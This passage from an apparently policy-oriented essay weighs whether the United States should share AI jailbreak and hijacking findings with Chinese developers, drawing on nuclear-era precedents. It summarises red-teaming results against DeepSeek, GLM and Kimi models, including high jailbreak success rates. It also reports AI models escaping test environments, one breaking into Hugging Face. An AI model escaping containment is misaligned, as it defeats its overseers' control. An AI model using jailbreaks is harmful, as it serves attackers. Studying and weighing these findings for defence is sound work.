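The technical objection is that a developer's online service may have filters that a downloaded model lacks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the centre ran DeepSeek's models on local computers. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, later avoided this problem by using DeepSeek's official service. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that three attacks each succeeded at least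 98 per cent of the time in every field tested, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. One was a jailbreak written for the previous model and posted on social media, which worked unchanged. The paper does not report results for American models, so its figures show that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak but not how much weaker they were than American ones.

At least one Chinese model does better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on the model and chose the most effective for each situation. None worked. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against an automated system that searched for new attacks, though not as long as the closed American models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when they were combined with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that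 involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

These samples are small, and the automated search covered only one attacker's task. CAISI also tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, but ran the Chinese ones on its own servers. It warns that the developers' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

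Later results do not show steady progress across the Chinese industry. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3 per cent of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4 per cent when they added the same short piece of text to each request. Some Chinese models still have faults that are easy to find, though GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese developer can do much better.

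Outsiders can't easily tell how well Chinese developers test their own models. Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with at least one release in the past year, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. The other five may have tested without publishing the results. The count also doesn't distinguish a developer that reported one result for one model from one that reports thoroughly every time. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, writes that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests. An American agency that gave them a working attack might therefore never learn whether they had used it to fix their models.

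### How a failure crosses the border

A fault in a Chinese model can harm Americans without any decision by the Chinese government. An American company may download an open-weight Chinese model and use it to build an agent that reads its staff's email. If a criminal hijacks the agent, the company is the victim. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January 2025 and the evaluation later that year.

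A criminal can also misuse a model directly, for instance by jailbreaking a Chinese model to get help attacking an American bank. Mindgard said a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 could run code on computers connected to it and reach the internet, which might make it a base for cyberattacks. Someone could misuse an American model against a Chinese target in the same way.

Sharing specific attacks helps less with direct misuse of open-weight models. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can modify it to remove its refusals, and then doesn't need a jailbreak. Struppek and colleagues also point out that a developer cannot repair copies people have already downloaded. But the developer could still use a reported jailbreak to improve its own online service and its next model, and many people who would misuse a model lack the skill or equipment to run and modify one.

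Hijacking differs from jailbreaking an open-weight model because the person who runs the agent wants it to be secure. A company that learns of a repaired version can switch to it, and a criminal who only controls an incoming email cannot undo the repair. The case for sharing working attacks with a rival is therefore stronger for hijacking.

Models can also do harm during testing, without an outside attacker. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an American security firm as saying that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a British government environment for cyber tests. The article reports similar breaches involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that distributes both Chinese and American models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing worries that a government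 could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Such a mistake could start a crisis even if the fault did little damage.

### What competitors and allies exchange

Competing companies have tested each other's models without sharing everything they know. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models through the ordinary developer API. Each company relaxed some of its external filters to let the other's tests run. They exchanged results before publishing their reports on 27 August (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).

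Anthropic used an automated tester built on a Claude model to hold more than a thousand long conversations with the models. Bowman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests, often without any elaborate pretext. All the models except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too easily.

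OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreak tests. Its jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and a program marked the answers. When staff read a large selection of the failures, they concluded that most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from marking errors. The program had often counted a polite refusal as compliance. A company that received only the success rate might have tried to fix a fault that wasn't there, so anyone who receives a rate needs at least some of the underlying conversations to check it.

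OpenAI also replayed conversations in which its red-teamers had attacked its own models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks better than o3 did, which OpenAI had expected because the attacks were aimed at its own models. Some attacks transfer poorly, even between leading developers' models.

Neither company gave the other its model's parameters, and Anthropic could not run tests that depended on seeing OpenAI's models' private reasoning. Each company ran its own tests, so it did not have to share them with the other. But both published examples of what had gone wrong, and OpenAI printed several complete prompts that had worked. The two competitors were more open about these details than Knight and Singer would want the two governments to be.

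The reports give only modest evidence that the exchange made models safer. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and credited a later improvement partly to its own training technique. OpenAI found Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders, useful because they covered areas it had not prioritised.

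The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a more formal arrangement. In 2025, its members, all American companies at the time, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. They keep these exchanges confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether members pass on working attacks or only descriptions. The agreement shows that competitors see some value in sharing, but unlike rival states, these companies operate under the same government and can sue each other in the same courts.

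The hijacking competition shows more clearly how to divide sensitive material. Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, but not those on its competitors' closed models. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received everything, and the public received the testing software and the 95 attacks on Qwen. The paper names no Chinese developer among the partners, so American companies received attacks on Chinese models that those models' developers may never have seen.

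CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that the centre will use the attack data to improve its tests. The British and American institutes also test models together, and in July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives success rates on ExploitBench, a public test on which Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) describes the American models as unnamed.

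The wider international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States and its partners set up in 2024 without China, has also run joint tests. Several institutes test the same model and compare results, and their published accounts mostly cover how testing choices, such as the language of a question, affect the score. These tests are a useful precedent for sharing methods, but they provide little evidence about sharing attacks with a rival.

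### When is a general warning enough?

Supporters of withholding can argue that a competent developer will find its own faults once told where to look, and this is largely true of common faults. FAR.AI's three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took roughly 15, 45 and 150 minutes of effort and required little expertise. A developer that knew the general class of each attack could have found something similar within days.

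GLM-5.2 offers some further support. NIST published hijacking rates for DeepSeek's models in 2025, and less than a year later another Chinese developer, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, which resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried. There is no public sign that the American government gave Z.ai any attacks. Z.ai may have paid no attention to the American results, but it evidently had enough information to defend against attacks that were already public.

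The reply is weaker for faults that only a few people know how to find. In the competition, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded about once in 200 tries. A developer would need similar talent or a good automated system to find the same faults. An automated system can easily make 200 attempts, but a developer without one would need to build it or get it from someone else. As the earlier discussion of scored tests showed, such a system could be more useful to a rival than a single attack.

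A general warning also does little for a developer whose own tests are misleading. Moonshot said its evaluations showed a high refusal rate, and OpenAI's marking program counted refusals as failures. In both cases, people had to look at particular conversations to find out what had happened. One or two working examples may be enough to correct a test, and the developer can then look for related faults itself. It would have to look for them anyway, because a model trained to refuse one exact wording may still accept a slightly different one.

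Sharing a working attack is useful only if the developer acts on it. The jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model was on social media, where the company could have read it, but the next model still failed against it every time. Either the company didn't know about the jailbreak, tried to fix it and failed, or didn't consider it a priority. A private message from Washington could have helped in the first case and perhaps the second, but not in the third.

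## When does sharing a detail do more good than harm?

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) offers a simple way to weigh a disclosure. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Sheehan writes, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. He is writing about talks on how to test models for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. If direct technical exchanges look too risky, he suggests the two countries discuss only broad approaches to testing.

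An official who tried to apply the test would first have to decide what the percentages measure. "Safer" might mean that 25 per cent fewer jailbreak attempts succeed. Suppose a technique cuts the success rate from 40 to 30 per cent, which makes the model 25 per cent safer by this measure. Someone who makes ten independent attempts would still get through at least once about 97 per cent of the time, compared with just over 99 per cent before.

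The capability figure can also mislead, because it is presumably an average. On a test that covers fifty subjects equally, a model could raise its average by 2 points by going from zero to full marks in one. That gain would be harmless in poetry, but in pathogen design the small change in the average would hide a serious danger. The official would need to know the gain in each sensitive field, and would still have no agreed way to weigh a point of safety against a point of capability.

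Sheehan's test also leaves out the risk that a rival will use what it learns to attack. A working jailbreak for an American model would pass the test easily, because it adds almost nothing to a rival's capability and could bring a large safety benefit if a Chinese model has the same fault. But the recipient could also use it against the American model. Any test for red-teaming knowledge has to include this risk, though Sheehan probably wasn't thinking of attacks, since his example is a technique that a developer adopts.

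### What each side would know anyway

Both percentages should also measure the change that the disclosure itself makes. If the rival would have worked out the technique next month, sharing it today only gives it to them a month sooner. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) make this comparison central to their analysis of when publishing research that has harmful uses helps defenders more than attackers. They were writing after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews.

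Publishing a detail helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have learned it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what a researcher publishes. Finished code helps people with little skill, while experts could often rebuild it from a written description. An original insight most helps experts who were already close to it.

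The same two considerations apply to defenders, who also need a remedy. A warning does little good if defenders already know about the problem, if nobody works on a solution, or if no effective solution exists. Even a good solution may be too expensive to adopt widely. A company can change its own website at once, but replacing the locks in a million buildings takes years.

This analysis raises a problem for Knight and Singer's rule of sharing methods but withholding specifics. A leading Chinese laboratory is near the top of the Goldilocks zone. If it learns a good general approach, it can probably work out many of the specifics itself, so the approach may be more valuable to it than the specifics. Withholding the exact wording of an attack does more to stop less skilled people, such as criminals who might obtain it through a leak. The rule therefore protects better against leaks than against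 the rival government, at least for attacks a skilled team could reconstruct.

Shevlane and Dafoe also warn researchers against arguing that publishing does no harm because another group is about to publish the same thing. If everyone reasons this way, everything gets published. They suggest researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" An American official can reasonably consider that a Chinese laboratory may discover a technique on its own, but it would be a mistake to share the technique just because another American institution might.

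### Why software security is a poor guide

In the GPT-2 debate, both sides borrowed ideas from software security. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought the arguments for disclosing flaws made sense for software because software is unusually easy to repair. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Other people are also likely to find the same flaw, so secrecy offers limited protection.

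Misuse of AI often cannot be fixed with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's ability to recognise each other by voice, which is useful and which no update can change. Detection software may not solve the problem either. When the developers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, filtered its output through a detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

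Their warning doesn't fully apply to an exchange between two governments, because it mainly concerned publication to the whole world and people who use AI as a weapon. A government that privately reports a jailbreak is telling a developer about a fault in the developer's own product, which is much closer to reporting a software flaw. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can also change the model for every user at once. But the repair is less reliable than a software patch. An attack may still work on the next model, as the DeepSeek jailbreak did, and no repair reaches open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

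Software security has changed since 2020. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, notes in a message titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that language models make it easier to work out an attack from a published fix. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint whose authors include researchers at NIST, cites a demonstration in which Claude Mythos Preview wrote attacks on web browsers within hours of seeing the fixes. A government that shared only the fix for a software flaw might therefore also be sharing the attack. The other big change is in how quickly different people find the same flaw.

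### How often do two people find the same flaw?

In 2017, two research teams published very different estimates of how often this happened. RAND studied about 200 zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about), according to *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017). CyberScoop quotes the main result, which is that other people had discovered about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years.

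Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked instead at more than 2,600 reported flaws in products such as the Chrome browser and the Android operating system. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw, and found a rate of 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. These figures correct the paper's first version, which also counted some automatic entries from Google's own testing system and some repeat reports by the same person. Removing those lowered the Chrome rate by about 3 points.

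The 12.7 per cent is not an annual rate, so it can't be compared directly with RAND's 5.7 per cent. The samples also differ, because RAND studied flaws in a private collection and Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had chosen to report. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected in The Intercept (2017) that RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public, whereas critics of government stockpiles worry about rediscoveries that other states and criminals keep secret.

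By 2026, maintainers of open-source software were describing much faster rediscovery of flaws. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April post to a security mailing list, that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others". Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer who posts as Greg KH (2026), replied that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall estimated that perhaps a third of valid security reports to Samba described a flaw someone else had also reported.

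Based on this experience, the Linux kernel documentation requires anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". The finder should still not publish the reproducer, the code or input that triggers the bug, and say only that one is available. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, according to Lbath and colleagues, and attackers tried to use it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

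Experiments offer mixed support for the maintainers' impression. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten cheap models source code containing 95 flaws that an AI system had already found. They ran each model four times and counted a flaw as found only if the model identified the same cause and danger. The best model, from OpenAI, found 65 of the flaws, and China's DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62. But the researchers work for AISLE, the company whose system had originally found the flaws, and they told the models which files to examine. Flaws that AI has already found are also likely to be easier for AI to find than typical flaws.

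*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on harder flaws and got a different result. GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws connected with Claude Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 found none, although the models again had information about where to look. Six flaws are too few to give a reliable success rate. Still, the two experiments suggest that AI has made many ordinary flaws easy to rediscover, but not the most difficult ones.

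It is also unclear how often the second finder is an attacker. According to Joos (2026), the security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the usual share. VulnCheck also found that attacks were coming sooner after a flaw became public, but Lbath and colleagues, using an American government catalogue, found no clear change. The duplicate reports show only how often people who report flaws find the same ones, so they would miss a rival state that kept its discoveries secret.

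### What a secret is worth in months

A simple calculation shows how rediscovery reduces the value of a secret. Suppose that other people find a flaw at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that nobody else has found it after t years is e^(−λt). Adding up that chance over a period of T years gives the average time for which the original finder is alone in knowing about it:

expected head start = (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

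If the chance of rediscovery within one year is p, then λ = −ln(1 − p). RAND's 5.7 per cent gives a λ of about 0.059, and a 90 per cent chance gives about 2.3.

| Chance that someone else finds the flaw within a year | Expected head start over one year | Expected head start over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 per cent | 11.7 months | 33.0 months |
| 12.7 per cent | 11.2 months | 29.6 months |
| 50 per cent | 8.7 months | 15.1 months |
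| 90 per cent | 4.7 months | 5.2 months |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the 12.7 per cent row uses the result from Herr and colleagues as if it were annual, and the 90 per cent figure doesn't come from a study. The table shows that the gap between the two 2017 estimates makes little difference over a single year. At 90 per cent, the head start is much shorter, and keeping the secret for two more years adds only about two weeks to it.

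The assumption of a constant rate is also inaccurate. If 5.7 per cent of RAND's flaws had been rediscovered every year, the total after 14 years would have been about 56 per cent, not 40. Some flaws are probably much harder to find than others, so those that have stayed secret for a long time are likely to stay secret for longer. Attacks on AI models also seem to vary in how hard they are to find. FAR.AI found its DeepSeek jailbreaks quickly, while successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 were rare.

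For an exchange with a rival, λ should be the rate at which that rival would find the flaw. The head start is then the average time by which sharing brings forward the rival's knowledge. A rough balance for a single disclosure would be:

net benefit = H × (b − c) − L

Here H is the head start in months, b is the monthly benefit to the sharing state if the rival's models are safer, c is the monthly harm the rival could do with the detail, and L is the expected harm if the detail leaks to anyone else. Nobody can measure b, c or L with much confidence. But the formula still shows a weakness in the common argument that sharing is safe because the rival will soon find the same thing anyway. If so, H is small and sharing does little harm, but it also does little good because the rival would soon have repaired the fault without help.

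The case for sharing is stronger if criminals are likely to find the flaw on their own. When American companies use the flawed Chinese model, each month without a repair is then more dangerous, so b is larger. A leak also matters less, because the people who would benefit from it may find the flaw anyway.

There may also be so many similar flaws that repairing one makes little difference. In the joint presentation *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Ablon, Herr and colleagues (2017) point out that a low rate of rediscovery could mean either that flaws are hard to find or that there are so many that two people rarely find the same one. In the second case, reporting a single flaw protects users only modestly, because an attacker can use another. For jailbreaks, this would lower both b and c, because the rival gains little safety from one example and its attackers could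 easily have found a different one.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

A rival's ability to discover attack tactics for itself depends partly on how good its models are. CAISI considers GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, the most capable open-weight model to date. The gap between the best open-weight and closed models is therefore a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, although a Chinese lab may have better models that it hasn't released.

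Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models match the scores of closed models on twelve security benchmarks about eight months later. They also cite estimates of four to seven months from the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. CAISI put GLM 5.3 about four months behind the American frontier. In a comparison by Anthropic, GLM 5.3 produced a complete attack on browser software in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. Selected partners had access to Mythos Preview four months before GLM 5.3 came out.

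The gap looks wider in work on real software. Open-weight systems first found real flaws without human help, with most of their reports correct, about ten months after the first system of any kind did. They took about 14 months to match an expert's accuracy. Lbath and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits, because a model may have an ability for some time before anyone documents its use. But they found no open-weight system that had matched Mythos on code that experts had already examined for years.

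A laboratory with a weaker model may still have excellent testers, and Sheehan thinks that future breakthroughs in testing could just as easily come from China. Much of the relevant work is also already public, so withholding it would gain nothing. Lbath and colleagues identified 6,604 sources from 2024 onwards that report how AI systems performed at finding, confirming or repairing flaws in real software. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for jailbreaks and hijacking with about 60 published attacks.

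The lag between American and Chinese models helps in deciding when to share a test. If American developers see a dangerous ability first and Chinese models acquire it four to eight months later, a warning could reach Chinese developers before they release a model with that ability. A test is less useful for safety if it arrives after the release, but sharing it very early, with an automatic scorer, could help a developer train the ability into its model sooner.

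### Do a few months matter?

These figures could mean that withholding hardly matters. In the RAND commentary, Elmgren concedes that China's skilled researchers will probably discover most of the same technical secrets eventually, so hoarding them may only cause a delay. Lbath and colleagues similarly conclude that restricting access to the best models delays the spread of their abilities by only months, and that defenders should assume attackers already have them.

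Elmgren answers that a lead of even a few months could still be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. If the pace doubled, four months would bring as much progress as eight months do now. A state that was ahead then might also use its better models to build the next ones, extending its lead.

That is a good reason to withhold an unpublished elicitation technique, but a much weaker one to withhold an ordinary jailbreak. Faster progress also makes it more dangerous to delay repairs, because a fault left unrepaired for four months could then affect a far more capable model. The AI systems that speed up research can also speed up rediscovery, as the Linux developers found, which would shorten the head start just as it became more valuable.

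### Weighing a single disclosure

If a hijacking attack works on both an American and a Chinese model, it makes sense for the American developer to repair its own model before sharing the attack. Until then, the expected harm from sharing is high because the recipient could use the attack at once. After a repair that holds up under repeated testing, the expected harm falls sharply, while the benefit stays high if American companies use the Chinese model in their products. Even then, a small change to the attack could defeat the repair, and a leak could endanger other models with the same weakness.

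Sharing an unpublished harness that improves a model's performance on many tasks is harder to justify. It would help the rival measure the most harm its own models could do, but the American developer could not make a repair that reduced the harm from sharing it. Sharing would do more good than harm only if the rival was about to discover the harness anyway, and even then it would do little good.

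An automatic scorer for dangerous biology questions is the hardest of these cases to judge. It could stop a Chinese developer from releasing a model that helps people make weapons, which would benefit Americans too. But someone could also train a model to score well on it, and a leak might help people far less capable than either government. Sheehan's percentages would not settle whether to share it, because the average gain in capability could be tiny. The decision should depend on whether the Chinese developer already has an adequate test, and whether the two sides could run the scorer without handing it over.

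## What did nuclear rivals share, and what did they hold back?

In the early 1960s, the United States wanted the Soviet Union to copy the permissive action link, a coded lock that made nuclear weapons safer. Knight and Singer cite this lock as a precedent. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had good reason to help its enemy, provided it could do so without explaining how it designed its bombs.

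### Locks for an enemy's weapons

American officials first wanted the locks to guard against misuse by their own allies and soldiers. The United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, and according to the National Security Archive, officials hoped to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, President John F. Kennedy ordered the purchase of locks for all the weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

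The administration then let the Soviet Union know about the locks. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a public speech that December, and American scientists passed on the idea to Soviet colleagues. They explained what the locks were for and roughly how they worked, but kept back the circuits, the codes and how a lock connected to the rest of a warhead. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, but it is hard to say how much the American disclosure contributed, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control of their weapons.

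The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), explains why sharing knowledge of nuclear weapon locks worked with the Soviet Union but not with China or Pakistan. A state can explain a simple device to a rival without revealing how its weapons work. The first locks were simple enough that a competent engineer who heard the idea could design one. Later locks were more complex and more closely tied to the weapon's own electronics, so a useful explanation would have given away part of the weapon's design. Explaining a complex device also takes long conversations between specialists who have dealt with each other before.

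In 1982, China asked the United States for nuclear weapon locks. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, brought the request back to Washington after visiting the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted. Their legal argument was also doubtful, since the treaty's ban on assistance applies to help for states without nuclear weapons, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

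The refusal may not have kept the technology from China for long. In a 1994 paper for the Energy Department, Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, and his colleagues suggested that Russia might already have helped China with the locks. They were guessing, but if they were right, the United States lost a chance to influence how China's locks worked, and China got them anyway.

In Pakistan's case, the obstacle was the fear about readiness mentioned earlier. A country that doesn't fully trust its controls may store its warheads apart from its missiles, which makes an unauthorised launch difficult. With reliable locks, its commanders might feel safe keeping assembled weapons ready to fire, and a crisis could then turn nuclear faster.

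RAND also blames a lack of earlier engagement for the failures with China and Pakistan. Hecker's account casts doubt on this explanation for China, whose scientists had been visiting American nuclear laboratories since the 1970s. Agnew's Chinese hosts knew him well enough to let him walk through their test tunnels. Personal contact made the request possible, but Washington kept to its policy and refused.

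### Measuring a bomb without seeing inside it

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. They spent more than a decade disagreeing about how to measure each other's explosions, which delayed ratification. Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to settle the question by experiment, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*.

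The result was the Joint Verification Experiment. The United States set off a nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union set off another at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each country had a team with its own instruments at both sites. The American team used CORRTEX, a method that relies on a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how quickly the cable gets shorter. A bigger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the visitors could work out the size of the blast without learning how the host had built the bomb.

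On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). It was too early for a considered scientific verdict, and the White House was trying to persuade Moscow to accept the method. Better evidence is that the two governments later used the comparison to agree on rules for checking tests, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

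The experiment was easy to design in one respect, because the treaty limited a single number that an outsider could measure from a distance. An inspector who has to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead has a harder task, because the warhead's radiation can reveal its contents and how its parts fit together, which the owner wants to hide.

One solution is an information barrier, a computer that sits between the radiation detector and the inspector. It compares the secret measurement with an agreed standard and turns on a green or red light, which is all the inspector sees. American laboratories showed a prototype to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000, and Britain and Norway later built one together. But these were demonstrations, and no treaty depended on them.

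Both sides have to trust the computer, but either could tamper with it. The warhead's owner might rig it to show green for a fake, and the inspector might hide something in it that records the measurement. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspections much more complex and are hard to certify, so they could even reduce confidence in future treaties.

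Their alternative, published in 2014, avoids measuring the secret. It borrows from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The host country presents a reference item, which both sides accept as a genuine warhead, and a test item that it says is identical. Neutrons pass through each item and reach an array of detectors holding tiny droplets, which turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them. Dense parts of the warhead let fewer neutrons through, so the bubbles would normally form a picture of the inside.

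To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector with bubbles beforehand, choosing the number so that

bubbles loaded beforehand + bubbles expected from a genuine item = the same total everywhere

The table gives an example with a total of 5,000, the figure in the researchers' simulations. The other numbers are invented.

| What the neutrons pass through | Loaded beforehand | Added by the neutrons | Total the inspector sees |
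|---|---|---|---|
| A dense part | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| A light part | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| A dense part with some material missing | 4,000 | 1,800 | 5,800 |

A genuine item gives the same total in every detector, so the inspector sees a blank picture. Missing material produces a total that is too high. Because real counts vary by chance, the host also has to load the detectors with suitable random variation. Otherwise, the scatter in the totals could reveal something about the item.

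A dishonest host might load one of the two arrays to match a fake warhead, so the inspector chooses at random which array to use on the reference item and which on the test item. Half the time, the rigged array is used on the genuine warhead and the totals come out wrong. If the host does this for n rounds, its chance of escaping detection is (1/2)ⁿ, or about 3 per cent after five rounds. Glaser (2015) puts the confidence after five rounds at 95 per cent.

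*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) presented the researchers' first results, which came from calculations. That September, Sandia National Laboratories held a tabletop exercise to explore how the method might be used in an arms control agreement. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Sébastien Philippe and colleagues showed experimentally, using neutrons, that they could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The objects were stand-ins for warheads. A real inspection would also need a way to establish that the reference item was genuine, because the method can show only that two objects match.

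### The laboratory exchanges with China

During the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists began working together directly. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) dates the formal programme to July 1994, when the State Department asked the Energy Department to set it up. Hecker says it grew out of more than a decade of visits. The Soviet Union's recent collapse had left nuclear material poorly guarded, and Hecker wanted to know whether China had similar problems.

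After visiting Chinese laboratories, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons did not appear to have "one-point safety", a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the explosive around the core goes off accidentally at a single point. They also seemed to lack newer explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. The Chinese scientists were interested in working on such problems, and Hecker recommended that cooperation include weapons safety.

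One-point safety is an example of the complex technology that Ding describes. An engineer can add a simple lock to an existing weapon, but one-point safety depends on the weapon's design, and advice on achieving it could also help a country build a better bomb. The State Department left it out and limited the first exchanges to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised these exchanges. The laboratories later worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, checking compliance with treaties, controlling exports, and energy and the environment. In June 1998, they spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material.

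The United States learned a great deal too. Chinese officials had let American scientists and intelligence staff visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. The visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the size of Chinese explosions more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

But friendly relations did not slow China's weapons programme. On 7 October 1994, while Hecker's delegation was visiting China's main weapons laboratory, the laboratory tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur. Hecker did not know at the time. He cites the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who says the test demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads.

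### The Cox Report

The exchanges ended after a scandal over alleged Chinese espionage. In June 1998, the House of Representatives created a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee later extended its inquiry to espionage at the nuclear laboratories. Its members from both parties approved the report unanimously (Congressional Research Service, *China's Technology Acquisitions*) and published a declassified version in May 1999. The committee said China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88, which the United States deploys on submarine-launched missiles (Congressional Research Service, *China*).

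Later that year, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) published a detailed rebuttal, *The Cox Committee Report*. They complained that the committee never made clear how much China had learned by itself or from published work. They found no information tracing China's weapons to American sources, and thought it extremely unlikely that China could produce a new generation of warheads from stolen information without testing them. The rebuttal came from people with a stake in the matter, since its editor had directed the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory and one contributor still worked there. They also acknowledged that some of the committee's evidence might still be classified.

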